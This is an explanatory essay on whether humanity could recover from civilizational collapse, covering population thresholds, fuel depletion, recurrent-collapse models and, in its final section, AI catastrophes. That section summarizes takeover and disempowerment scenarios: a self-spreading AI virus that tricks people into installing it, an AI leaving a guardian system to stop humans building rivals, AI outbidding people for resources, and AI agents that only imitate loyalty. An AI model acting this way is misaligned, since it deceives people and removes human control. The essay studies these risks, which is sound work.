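The state at 5 million is stable against small disturbances, because people forget minor improvements faster than they make new ones. Only a large change, such as the discovery of farming, could lift the carrying capacity, K, above 20 million. Contact between groups could also help. In the model of *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, separate groups combine their inventions when people migrate between them, and some combinations let the land support more people.

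Rodriguez describes a different kind of trap, in which farmers who grow barely enough to eat cannot risk a harvest on an untested method, even a promising one. This would hold back a large population as well as a small one.

With 8 million people, survivors would at first be below the threshold of 20 million and would forget techniques faster than they invented them. But if they kept farming and grew by 1 per cent a year while land was plentiful, they would pass 20 million in about a century, having lost less than 1 per cent of their techniques. They would be more likely to fall into the trap if they forgot techniques faster. At 0.1 per cent a year, the threshold would be 200 million, which is as many people as ancient farming could feed.

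The first rise of civilization suggests that forgetting is usually slower than that. By Kremer's figures, only about 4 million people were alive in 10,000 BCE, yet their descendants escaped stagnation. Either the threshold was lower than 4 million or farming raised the population above it. World population did stay close to 190 million between the years 200 and 600, but then it grew again.

### Farming began several times, industry once

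Survivors who lost both farming and industry would have to repeat two of the largest changes in human history. Our species took most of its existence to develop farming.

Yet once the climate became warm and steady about 11,700 years ago, people in several unconnected regions began to farm within about 5,000 years of each other. This is good evidence that farming doesn't require rare luck. Rodriguez therefore expects survivors to farm again within years, given a suitable climate. That assumes they still have domesticated seeds, perhaps from one of the world's seed vaults, and know how to grow them. People who had to start from wild plants could take thousands of years, as their ancestors did.

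The industrial revolution began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, but this is weaker evidence that it depended on luck than it seems. Ships and trade already connected much of the world, so Britain's methods spread before anyone else could invent them. Farming could develop separately in the Americas and the Old World because neither could learn it from the other.

Some historians believe industrialization nearly began earlier. Rome had growing trade, coal production and demand for consumer goods around the first century. Under China's Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), people used printing, blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines, and the number of registered households nearly tripled in about 120 years. This growth stalled in the thirteenth century.

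Historians disagree about why Britain industrialized and Rome and China did not. Some think industry needed only a large enough market, which would mean that Rome and China were unlucky. Others stress natural resources, including those that empires took from their colonies. Still others think Britain succeeded because it combined a large market and natural resources with high wages, cheap coal, educated inventors and a culture that rewarded experiment. The more of these conditions industry needs, the longer survivors of a collapse might take to industrialize again.

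The average wait is hard to estimate from a single case. Suppose industry has a constant chance of appearing each year once people farm, and that it first appeared after 10,000 years. If the average wait were 3,300 years, there would be a 5 per cent chance of waiting 10,000 years or more. If it were 195,000 years, there would be a 5 per cent chance of waiting 10,000 years or less. Averages between these two fit the evidence better. Survivor bias may distort this evidence too.

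### Rodriguez's estimate

Rodriguez nevertheless attempts an estimate in the draft on technological stagnation, written in 2019 and 2020 and posted in 2022. Rodriguez assumes that the survivors have lost industry and domesticated crops but soon return to farming. Industry would then take 10,000 years on average to return without any help from the old civilization, or 90,000 if the British industrial revolution came early by luck and only one history in ten would have had one so soon.

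Rodriguez then considers how much faster or slower the second attempt would be.

| Influence | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Depleted resources and leftover equipment | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books and objects | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
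| All together | 2.7 to 90 times |

Rodriguez's best guess is that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, which comes from dividing 10,000 years by 90 and by 2.7. Dividing 90,000 years the same way gives the pessimistic range, 1,000 to 33,000 years. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez was more confident and put recovery at "a couple of thousands of years at the longest". A commenter on the draft expects survivors to be "well into the 20th century" within ten years in most cases, because they would know basic physics and have generators and books everywhere.

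Most of the speed-up in the table comes from institutions and values, the factor that Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without that factor, the best guess becomes 1,100 to 18,000 years and the pessimistic range 10,000 to 165,000. Survivors who understood the scientific method would have an advantage over medieval farmers. But people who have lost farming have probably also lost their schools, courts and laboratories, and a habit of experiment might not last many generations without them.

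The ranges also describe average waits, so the actual wait could be longer than even the pessimistic figure of 33,000 years. If the chance of recovery is constant and the average wait is 33,000 years, one wait in 20 lasts longer than 99,000 years.

### How likely is recovery before extinction?

Rodriguez's estimate of a 97 to 99.99 per cent chance of recovery depends on both these waiting times and the natural extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 a year. The table shows humanity's chance of surviving for three lengths of time at that rate and at the higher limit based on our own species' survival.

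| Time needed | 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 87,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3,700 years | 99.6% | 96% |
| 33,000 years | 96% | 68% |
| 250,000 years | 75% | 6% |

The time in the last row is roughly how long our species took to develop industry after it first appeared, which Rodriguez treats as a rough upper bound. Even over that span, humanity would have a three-in-four chance of surviving at the lower rate.

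The table gives the chances of surviving for long enough, which equal the chances of recovery only if industry is certain to return in that time. A 5 per cent chance that industry could never return would reduce the 96 per cent in the table to about 91 per cent. That reduction is larger than the one natural disasters cause over 33,000 years at the lower rate.

The calculation also covers only natural dangers, and it applies a rate based on the whole genus to survivors who may be few or crowded into one region. It treats the speed of recovery and the risk of extinction as unrelated, although poor soil or a harsh climate would slow recovery and make extinction more likely.

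### Could industry start without easy coal and oil?

The first industrial societies used the coal that was easiest to reach, and much of it is now gone. Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* reports the view of Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to rebuilding civilization and supervised Rodriguez's draft. Asked whether an industrial civilization could arise without fossil fuels, he answers, "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult." These fuels provide most of the heat that people need to smelt metal, make glass and concrete, and produce artificial fertiliser.

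Dartnell thinks survivors' best chance is to burn wood for heat and generate electricity from renewable sources. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, he says that mirrors concentrating sunlight can drive a generator but can't easily reach the temperature of a blast furnace. Survivors would therefore still have to burn something to make iron.

Charcoal, made by heating wood with little air, burns hotter than coal and is renewable, but producing it takes a lot of land. Britain produced about 50 million tons of coal in 1850. If a hectare of managed woodland yielded a ton of charcoal a year, replacing that coal would take 50 million hectares, more than twice the area of Great Britain. A smaller society could manage with less and could place its ironworks in heavily forested regions, but it would still have to divide its land between wood and crops.

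Electricity would be easier to restore. A generator needs little more than a magnet that spins inside a coil of wire, and wind or water can turn it. Rodriguez reports that researchers fitted one to a traditional windmill and generated more than 50,000 kilowatt hours in a year. Counting all uses of energy, it takes 40,000 kilowatt hours a year to support the average European and 90,000 to support the average American. During the war in Bosnia, people built floating generators from car alternators and scrap. Survivors could do the same with salvaged alternators long before they could make their own.

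Some coal also remains within easy reach. The North Antelope Rochelle Mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. It is a surface mine, so digging there doesn't require very advanced technology. Rodriguez concludes that enough fuel is left to industrialise once or even a few times, though less would remain after each attempt. But one huge mine helps only people who live near it or can transport its coal, whereas British coal in 1850 was close to the factories that burned it.

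Expensive fuel could stall recovery, not just delay it. In a Malthusian economy, incomes keep rising only if output grows faster than population. If costly fuel prevented that, each new furnace or waterwheel would support a few more people at the old standard of living, and nobody would have savings to invest in the next one. Small families would make this less likely, because output would not have to grow as fast to raise incomes.

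### What could survivors reuse?

Metal would be plentiful at first. Survivors could melt down cars, bridges and machines without mining or refining any ore. In the 1980s, a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. Salvaged parts could save more time. The first precise metal screws took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, but one good screw from an old lathe can be used to cut many others. Many objects would rust beyond use within decades, though people with a furnace could still recover the iron.

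A few materials would be harder to obtain. Industry needs sulphur to make sulphuric acid, and miners have already taken most of the sulphur from easily reached volcanic deposits. Survivors could extract sulphur from pyrite, a common mineral, but they would need to know more chemistry. Rubber comes from a few places in the tropics, so people elsewhere would need long-distance trade before they could make tyres.

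Books would save the most time, if people could still read them. In a draft, Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 700,000 of them in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear allies. About 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, however, Rodriguez recalls a world total of about 120,000. Even a few hundred libraries would contain most of the basic science that took humanity centuries to discover.

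But a slow recovery might take longer than paper lasts. Books can rot within years in a humid climate, though they may last for centuries in a dry one. If half of the 80,000 libraries were lost each century, about 80 would remain after 1,000 years and one after 1,600. To keep the knowledge longer, people would have to copy it. Robert Wiblin notes in the interview that much of ancient India's writing disappeared because scribes had to copy texts so often and at such expense. A printing press would make copying much cheaper, and Wiblin expects someone would work out how to set type again within a century or two.

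The most valuable information is often simple. Rodriguez estimates that with manure, wood ash, crushed bones and crop rotation, each farm worker could feed five other people, freeing them for other work. Soap, latrines and boiled water prevent many infections, and a mixture of sugar, salt and clean water saves children with severe diarrhoea. None of this requires industry, and parents could teach it to their children without books.

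More advanced techniques are harder to recover from books or examples. Europeans could still see the Pantheon's concrete dome in Rome, but Rodriguez writes that they mostly lost the ability to build in concrete until 1824. During the Cold War, spies obtained a missile's designs, but their country still could not build it because the drawings left out much of what its original engineers knew from practice. But these cases are exceptions. Rodriguez found many more in which people who came across a new device, such as a gun, soon learned to make it and then improved it.

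People might also refuse to rebuild, particularly if technology had caused the catastrophe. Rodriguez doubts that this would last, because every group would have to keep refusing for humanity to remain stagnant. Japan kept out much foreign technology for a long time, for political reasons, but changed course when foreign warships showed how vulnerable it had become. A single group that adopted guns and steam engines could put its neighbours under the same pressure.

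### If the climate stayed hot

Rodriguez has become more worried about stagnation since writing the draft because of the risk of extreme warming, which might last hundreds of thousands of years. Salvaged tools and books would not help much if crops failed in most years, and they would be gone long before the climate cooled.

How much this would hinder survivors depends on what early farmers needed from the climate. If they mainly needed steady seasons, survivors might still farm in cool regions of a hotter world, as long as the weather there was predictable. If they needed temperatures close to those of the past 10,000 years, much less land would be suitable for farming, perhaps too little to support an industrial society.

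In the worst case, the climate would prevent farming for 200,000 years. At a natural extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, humanity would have about a 21 per cent chance of dying out in that time, even if foragers were no more vulnerable than before. A one-in-ten chance of such a climate would add about 2 percentage points to the risk of extinction and about 18,000 years to the average length of stagnation. The added extinction risk is roughly five times the risk from natural disasters during a 3,700-year recovery.

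## Could collapse and rebuilding repeat without end?

A civilization that regained industry could also regain nuclear weapons and collapse again. In a recurrent collapse, this cycle keeps repeating, so humanity recovers each time without getting far beyond today's technology.

### What cause could keep returning?

Bostrom argues that recurrent collapse needs an unusual cause, one strong enough to bring down civilization everywhere but too weak to kill everyone. It must also have this effect each time people rebuild to a certain level, regardless of chance events in their history and even if they try hard to learn from their predecessors.

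Nuclear war comes closest to a cause of collapse that could repeat without end. Every industrial civilization would discover the same physics, and a nuclear war could destroy industry but leave millions alive. But people who can build nuclear weapons do not always use them on that scale, and nobody has since the first ones were built in 1945. Even if each civilization had a 90 per cent chance of destroying itself this way, the chance of ten in a row doing so would be 35 per cent, and of fifty in a row 0.5 per cent. Each war would also have to leave survivors, and one much worse than the others might not.

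Bostrom also asks why we live in the first cycle if long series of cycles are common. Suppose a history with one cycle and a history with 20 equally populous cycles seem equally likely. A person picked at random from everyone who ever lives would certainly be in the first cycle if the history is short, but would have only a 1 in 20 chance of being in it if the history is long. Finding ourselves in the first cycle would then lower the probability of the long history from 50 to about 5 per cent. However, the long history contains 20 times as many people. If that makes our existence 20 times as likely, the two effects cancel out. Philosophers disagree about which reasoning is right, so our place in the first cycle is weak evidence against recurrent collapse.

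### A chain of cycles

Suppose a cycle can end in three ways. With probability s, people reach lasting success, meaning a civilization so secure that it never collapses. With probability x, they go extinct. Otherwise, their civilization collapses and a new cycle begins with the same probabilities.

Let P be the chance of eventual success at the start of a cycle. People either succeed in this cycle or collapse and face the chance P again, so

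P = s + (1 − s − x)P, which gives P = s/(s + x)

The expected number of cycles, N, follows in the same way. There is always one cycle, and each collapse leads to another N on average:

N = 1 + (1 − s − x)N, which gives N = 1/(s + x)

If each cycle has a 30 per cent chance of lasting success, a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 60 per cent chance of collapse, humanity has a 75 per cent chance of eventually succeeding and a 25 per cent chance of dying out. Reaching either outcome takes 2.5 cycles on average. The chance that the first ten cycles all end in collapse is 0.6 per cent.

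If success and extinction are both ten times less likely, at 3 and 1 per cent, the average number of cycles rises to 25, but the chance of eventual success is still 75 per cent. In this model, frequent collapses therefore do not reduce humanity's chance of eventual success, as long as the ratio of success to extinction stays the same.

Repeated collapses make eventual success much less likely if each one makes the next attempt harder. Suppose the chance of success starts at 30 per cent and halves after every collapse, while the chance of extinction stays at 10 per cent. The halving lowers the chance of eventual success from 75 to 45 per cent and raises the average number of cycles from 2.5 to 5.5.

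Collapse and rebuilding could repeat for ever only if the chances of extinction and of success in each cycle both fell towards zero fast enough, like the falling exit rate discussed earlier. If extinction were impossible in the last example, the chances of success in all future cycles would add up to only 0.6, and 51 per cent of histories would never leave the cycle.

### Arepo's three models

In *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, the forum author Arepo divides each cycle into stages. After a collapse, people struggle to survive, then live in a preindustrial society and later an industrial one. They then enter a "time of perils", when they have weapons that could bring down their civilization but no self-sustaining settlements on other planets. If they get through it, they settle other planets and eventually other star systems, which Arepo treats as lasting success. Each of Arepo's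 models is a Markov chain, in which the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one.

In the cyclical model, a civilization's chances depend only on its stage. In the decay model, they also depend on the number of past collapses, so they can worsen each time. The perils-focused model divides the time of perils into years of progress, so that it can include smaller setbacks. For example, if the yearly risk of collapse is 0.2 per cent, a depression that sets progress back ten years lowers the chance of getting through the time of perils without one by about 2 per cent. If a collapse would reduce the chance of eventual success by a fifth, the depression reduces that chance by about 0.4 per cent.

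What people should save for their successors depends on how quickly the chances of recovery fall with each collapse. If they fall quickly, humanity has only a few attempts at rebuilding, so leaving resources for each one matters more than speeding up recovery. If they fall slowly, humanity might have hundreds of attempts, and even a mild but very long-lasting harm, such as a build-up of toxic metals, could do serious damage by slightly lowering the odds each time.

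*An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (Arepo, 2023) treats our time of perils separately from all later ones. A later civilization would have to survive its own equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis to get back to where we are, with almost no fossil fuels left, but it could also learn from the earlier catastrophe.

Anyone can enter their own guesses into the calculators in *two tools for rethinking existential risk*. In an early estimate that Arepo warns against taking too seriously, humanity has a 52 per cent chance of reaching other stars from its present position. The chance is 28 per cent for a later civilization in its own time of perils and 23 per cent for a preindustrial society after a collapse. These figures imply that the preindustrial society has about an 82 per cent chance of reaching a time of perils, which it must pass through first. Most of the drop from 52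 to 23 per cent therefore comes from having to face the time of perils again with worse odds, rather than from failing to recover industry.

### Longer in danger

The terms might be worse partly because each civilization uses up the resources that are easiest to reach. Arepo's 2025 essay *fruit picking as an existential risk* compares these to the apples on a tree's lowest branches. If people fall and have to reinvent their ladders, they will find the remaining apples higher up. Scarcer resources slow progress, so a successor civilization spends longer in the time of perils.

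Let q be the yearly chance of collapse, Y the length of our own time of perils in years, and f the factor by which each collapse lengthens the next one. Civilization number k then gets through with probability

(1 − q)^(Y · f^(k − 1))

If the yearly risk is 0.3 per cent and the dangerous period lasts 155 years, we have 75 years left to survive, having already survived 80 since 1945. Our chance of surviving them is 0.997 to the power of 75, or about 80 per cent. If depletion makes a successor take four times as long, it must survive 620 years, and its chance is about 16 per cent. Even without depletion, the successor's chance would be only 63 per cent, because it would have to survive all 155 years.

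Both inputs are rough. The yearly risk is a fairly pessimistic total of published estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Arepo also derives a yearly risk of 1.6 per cent from nuclear near misses, and that figure would cut our own chance to 30 per cent. The 155 years come from a forecast that gave roughly even odds of a self-sustaining colony on Mars by 2100. But Arepo defines success as spreading to the stars and staying there, and a single Mars colony would fall far short of that. If the dangerous period lasts 360 years and the yearly risk stays at 0.3 per cent, our chance is 43 per cent and the successor's is 1 per cent.

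The factor f matters even more. The table applies the formula to all later civilizations, using a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent and a period of 155 years. It assumes that people always rebuild and never go extinct. The last column compares how much expected success humanity would lose through a collapse today with how much it would lose through extinction.

| Factor per collapse (f) | Next civilization gets through | Any later civilization gets through | Loss from collapse compared with extinction |
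|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 100% | 0% |
| 1.4 | 52% | 84% | 13% |
| 2 | 39% | 50% | 44% |
| 4 | 16% | 16% | 81% |
| 16 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 99.9% |

When f is 4 or more, the next civilization is effectively humanity's last chance, because a third civilization would need at least 2,480 years. Arepo considers all the values from 1.4 to 16 and thinks it is extremely hard to estimate f even to within a factor of ten. We therefore can't tell from the table whether a collapse would be a minor setback in the long run or nearly as bad as extinction.

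### Would each attempt really be harder?

Rodriguez and the researcher Carl Shulman have suggested that later civilizations might develop as easily as ours did, or more easily, because we leave so much refined material above ground. Arepo replies that this material would help only once, and only if people rebuild soon. Much of the metal might corrode into scattered particles within about 500 years. Recycling also loses some of it. If each round loses 5 per cent and takes place every ten years, half the metal is gone after about 130 years.

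A long gap has advantages too. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* notes that a civilization arising after more than 10,000 years might be better placed than one arising after 500, because forests would have regrown and the excess carbon dioxide would have left the air. But phosphorus, which all crops need, would not return to its old deposits so quickly. Arepo very roughly estimates that known reserves could supply between 2 and 14 civilizations.

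Knowledge could offset some of the depletion. A commenter on *fruit picking as an existential risk* points out that solar power is now cheaper than coal power, so descendants who knew how to make solar panels might not need coal. But the panels are cheap because large factories make them with an industrial supply chain. So the knowledge would help most after people had rebuilt much of their industry, which is also when the time of perils begins.

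Michael Dickens, another commenter, objects that the apple tree comparison shows why it might be hard to rebuild the ladders, but not why it would be hard to climb higher afterwards. Arepo accepts this flaw in the comparison. The argument holds only if resources remain scarce after recovery and this scarcity slows progress towards safety in particular.

It also depends on the yearly risk staying the same when progress slows. This might be true of nuclear war, since a stockpile of warheads is dangerous every year, however slowly other technology advances. But if most of the danger comes from new inventions, slower progress would spread that danger over more years. A successor that took four times as long would then face a quarter of the yearly risk, and its chance of getting through would be 63 per cent, the same as with no depletion.

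History gives limited support for a constant risk of collapse. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* finds that past farming civilizations were about as likely to end when old as when young. But these were regional societies without nuclear weapons, and their record cannot show how the risk to a worldwide industrial civilization would change with its rate of progress.

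People might also learn from a collapse. Survivors who knew that nuclear war had destroyed the old world might be more careful with nuclear weapons, and *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* allows that the first few successors could even have better prospects than ours for this reason. If caution halved the yearly risk to 0.15 per cent, the chance that a successor with f = 4 would get through its 620 dangerous years would rise from 16 to 39 per cent. But the memory of the collapse would have to last through the whole recovery and then through those years as well.

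Repeated collapses, like a very long stagnation, would also be evidence that the odds are worse than we thought. Suppose we are 90 per cent sure that each cycle has a 60 per cent chance of ending in collapse, but think there is a 10 per cent chance that the true figure is 99 per cent. After ten collapses in a row, we should be 94 per cent sure of the higher figure.

### Ten simulated futures

In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated collapse and recovery over the next 1,000 years. Their ten scenarios come from a 2024 paper in the same series and range from an authoritarian state short of resources to an egalitarian society with plenty.

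In the model, a civilization begins with a stock of resources. Each year, it uses up a fixed amount of the stock and its technology improves by a fixed amount. It collapses when the stock runs out, or earlier if a random disaster strikes. It then loses part of its technology and lies dormant for a set number of years before regaining a fixed share of its original stock and starting again.

The Living with the Land scenario, for example, begins with a stock of 600 units and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It is dormant for about 100 years, then regains 10 per cent of its original stock, or 60 units, which last 24 years. From then on it repeats this cycle of about 124 years.

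Blanco and colleagues ran each scenario 200 times with slightly different values. Seven of the ten collapsed in every run. The table gives averages for some scenarios.

| Scenario | Collapses in 1,000 years | Share of time active |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | 0 | 100% |
| Deus Ex Machina | 1.5 | 91% |
| Ouroboros | 2 | 87% |
| Restoration | 7.5 | 57% |
| Living with the Land | 6.6 | 38% |

The authoritarian scenario, Big Brother is Watching, collapsed most often, nearly ten times on average. Golden Age and a scenario called Out of Eden could not collapse, because Blanco and colleagues set both their resource use and their risk of disaster to zero. The yearly chance of a disaster ranges from zero to 1 in 200 across the scenarios, which partly explains why some do so much better than others. Universe Today's *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?* mistakenly reports that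 background hazards are the same in every scenario.

In most scenarios that collapsed, the results depended mainly on how fast the civilization used its resources and how large a share of them it regained. The share of technology that survived a collapse made almost no difference, because technology affects nothing else in the model. A society with better tools neither uses fewer resources nor recovers sooner. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that they based the model's numerical values on assumptions about different kinds of government rather than on observation. Their dormant periods of 20 to 100 years are also short compared with Rodriguez's estimate of 100 to 3,700 years for regaining industry.

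A civilization counts as active in this model whenever it has any resources, however primitive. In Living with the Land, each collapse destroys 80 per cent of technology, and the 24 active years restore little of it. The equations imply that technology eventually peaks in each cycle at about 18 per cent of its starting level. This is closer to stagnation with small ups and downs than to repeated recovery.

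The simulations also cannot show whether cycling would end, because their equations include neither extinction nor lasting success. Both s and x are therefore zero, and the expected number of cycles is infinite. The cycles do not get worse either, because the civilization always regains the same share of its original stock. Ouroboros would settle into a cycle of about 285 years and repeat it for ever. If each cycle had a 1 per cent chance of ending in lasting success or extinction, Ouroboros would last 100 cycles on average, or about 28,500 years.

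### How long could the cycles last?

If each collapse and recovery takes 10,000 years, a billion years would contain 100,000 cycles. For an even chance of cycling that long, the chance that any one cycle ends in lasting success or extinction would have to be below about 1 in 144,000. But a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year is alone about 1 in 87 per cycle. The true natural risk may be lower, but it would have to be some 1,600 times lower, and the weapons that kept bringing down civilization would have to be incapable of killing everyone. Lasting success would also have to be almost impossible, even though each civilization came close enough to today's technology to destroy itself.

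Depletion could make success that unlikely, but it would also tend to stop the cycles. Once fuel, ores or phosphorus became too scarce to rebuild industry, the next collapse would leave only farmers or foragers, with little prospect of recovery. They would face the same natural disasters as any other stagnant population and would probably die out eventually.

Recurrent collapse would therefore eventually end in lasting success or extinction, though this could take a very long time by human standards. If each cycle lasted 10,000 years and had a 3 per cent chance of leading to lasting success and a 1 per cent chance of leading to extinction, it would take 25 cycles on average to reach one or the other. That is 250,000 years, roughly as long as our species has existed.

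## How should AI catastrophes be classified?

Artificial intelligence could bring down a civilization, as a nuclear war could, but the AI might still be operating afterwards. People often quantify the danger as "p(doom)", the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use the term to mean only human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Two forecasters who both answer 10 per cent may therefore be estimating the chances of different outcomes.

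The survivors' prospects would depend largely on what happened to the AI. It might have stopped running, still be running and control most of the world's resources, or be helping to hold society at a fixed level. Population biology and the history of technology are a good guide only if the AI has stopped.

### When the AI stops

An AI system doesn't have to be very capable to start a collapse. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* describes a computer virus that adapts to many kinds of hardware and writes messages that trick people into installing it. Such a virus could start a collapse by infecting only a few of the systems that control nuclear weapons. AI could also help terrorists make a biological weapon.

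If an AI causes a collapse with missiles or a disease, it plays no further part once the power stations fail and the computers stop. After that, 8 million survivors have the same exit rates as they would after any other disaster that did the same damage.

A far more advanced system could stop too. Turchin and Denkenberger mention a hardware fault that changes one digit in the description of its goals, bugs it introduces when rewriting its own code, and reasoning that leads it to conclude that its goals are arbitrary. They think a halt at such a late stage is improbable. But if one system ran the world's infrastructure, its halt would stop everything it controlled and could itself cause the collapse.

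Some machines might keep operating without the system that directed them. Turchin and Denkenberger give the example of military drones. If such drones raised the yearly chance of extinction from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 and broke down after a century, the risk of extinction over that century would be about 1 per cent, the same as over the next 10,000 years at the lower rate.

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, rank possible outcomes on five levels of safety. The second lowest is "AI survivors", in which a group lives on and may partly rebuild after the AI halts or leaves the Earth. They call this outcome unacceptable and think it would probably lead to extinction. But they expect technological civilization to recover after a nuclear attack that destroys the world's electronics to stop AI. It could then build dangerous AI again,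 so AI, like nuclear weapons, could become a recurring cause of collapse.

### When AI systems keep running

While the AI keeps running, people may be able to rebuild only if it lets them. In one of Turchin and Denkenberger's scenarios, a powerful AI has no interest in humans and moves into space, but leaves a guardian system behind to prevent them from building a rival AI. At first, people might live much as they do now, but they could not deflect asteroids or use AI to protect themselves from engineered diseases. The AI might also surround the Sun with solar collectors, leaving the Earth in the dark.

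Suppose people in such a world have a yearly chance of extinction of 1 in 10,000, and can rebuild only after the AI stops or leaves. If the yearly chance of the AI stopping or leaving is also 1 in 10,000, they have an even chance of outlasting it. If they do outlast it, they would almost certainly recover, given the recovery and extinction rates used earlier for an ordinary collapse. If the AI's yearly chance of stopping or leaving is instead 1 in a million, their chance of recovery is about 1 per cent. We cannot tell from demography which of these two yearly chances is closer to the truth, because that depends on how the AI works and what it is trying to do.

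Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without a war or sudden takeover. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they depend on human work. About 60 per cent of US output goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less and so have less influence over what the economy produces. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and AI companies could spend some of those profits to shape laws and public opinion. Anyone who tried to keep people in charge would be at a disadvantage against competitors who did not.

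Oppressive states have always needed human workers and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic human needs. AI could remove this limit on oppressive states by replacing those workers and soldiers.

Disempowerment by AI can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or public payments, but make fewer and fewer decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is booming, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy and nobody maintains the supply chains humans rely on.

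Absolute disempowerment could closely resemble stagnation after a collapse, with few people and little technology available to them. In a Malthusian world of farmers, a population that shrinks has more land per person, so people eat better and their numbers grow back. This might not happen after disempowerment, because AI systems could take over the vacant land.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse. People losing their jobs and influence might organise and fight back, which could slow or reverse the process. Even the expectation of powerful AI could set off major conflict, just as a false rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank. The objection is strongest for the early stages, when companies and armies still need people, because a strike would achieve little if nobody depended on the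 strikers.

It is also unclear whether such a world would be stagnant. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, which need not be human, so a civilization of AI systems could reach technological maturity while the remaining people lived in poverty. This would not count as permanent stagnation in Bostrom's four-part classification, but it might count as flawed realization if the AI civilization wasted most of what it could have achieved.

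Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the replacement of humans by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the AI is intelligent and sentient, meaning that it can have experiences such as pleasure and pain. Replacement by AI without experiences might not be a catastrophe either, if the AI created many other beings with good lives. According to *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, Ord's definition also doesn't exclude successors to humanity. Calling this outcome "stagnation" or "survival" without saying whose would hide the disagreement, so a classification should record separately what happens to people and what happens to civilization.

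### When someone keeps society in place

*What is lock-in?* defines lock-in as a situation in which some feature of the world stays stable for a long time, which is broad enough to include the Great Wall of China. For the survivors of a catastrophe, it matters more whether somebody is actively keeping their condition the same. Hunger and population growth could keep a world of farmers poor without anyone maintaining that condition. A lock-in is more like a house kept warm by a thermostat, because a government or an AI system responds to each disturbance and restores the old order.

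*What is lock-in?* distinguishes cases in which people act without AI, people use AI, or AI systems are in charge. AI could make a lock-in much more durable. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a regime can never be sure that its human supporters will stay loyal, but could more easily ensure the permanent loyalty of AI supporters. The paper compares this to scriptures and constitutions, which have helped institutions last for centuries partly because people can copy them unchanged. A world government would also have no rival states to overthrow it.

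Lock-in can happen without anyone intending it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes human institutions losing skilled staff and the ability to plan ahead as AI systems take over their work. Once an institution's capacity falls below a critical level, restoring it would mean diverting money from AI systems that do the job better, so nobody funds it and the institution keeps declining. This critical level resembles an Allee threshold, the size below which a population keeps shrinking.

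*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) gives a mathematical model in which people and AI systems learn from each other until a false belief becomes permanent. With N agents, this happens when

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ and λ₂ measure how much people and AI systems trust each other. With 101 agents and equal trust in both directions, the threshold is a trust of 0.1. In 15 simulations slightly below the threshold, beliefs moved towards the truth. In 15 slightly above it, they all settled on a false value. The model describes beliefs rather than technology, but a society that was permanently wrong about what it could build might stop trying.

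Active maintenance could keep a regime in power for a very long time. Suppose a serious revolt breaks out once a century and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The regime then lasts 100,000 years on average. If it also learns from each revolt and halves the next one's chance of success, the chances that each revolt succeeds add up to only 0.2 per cent, so the regime has a 99.8 per cent chance of never falling to a revolt.

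Natural disasters could still end a locked-in regime. But unlike scattered farmers, a regime with advanced technology might be able to deflect asteroids and store food for decades, so it could reduce its chances of extinction as well as of reform. We therefore cannot conclude from population biology that a lock-in must end.

Such a regime would have to keep its own computers and factories running, even if it kept most people in stagnation by allowing them only ploughs and oxen. It could also freeze society near today's level, which would be a case of what Bostrom calls plateauing.

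It is uncertain whether AI would make regimes so stable. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI would make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because AI agents can only imitate loyalty and may act against the regime, and because workers who have lost their jobs become discontented. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* argues that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but calls this one of the weakest points in its argument and its earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

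### How existing schemes divide the cases

*What is lock-in?* describes Ord's division of existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. A dystopia can be undesired, enforced or desired. Gradual disempowerment could lead to an undesired dystopia, in which hardly anybody wants the situation but people cannot coordinate to change it. A dictator with loyal AI soldiers would create an enforced one, in which a small group imposes its wishes on the rest. In a desired dystopia, people want the world they have, but are misguided and miss something far better. The scheme includes only unrecoverable collapses, so it leaves out those with a good chance of recovery.

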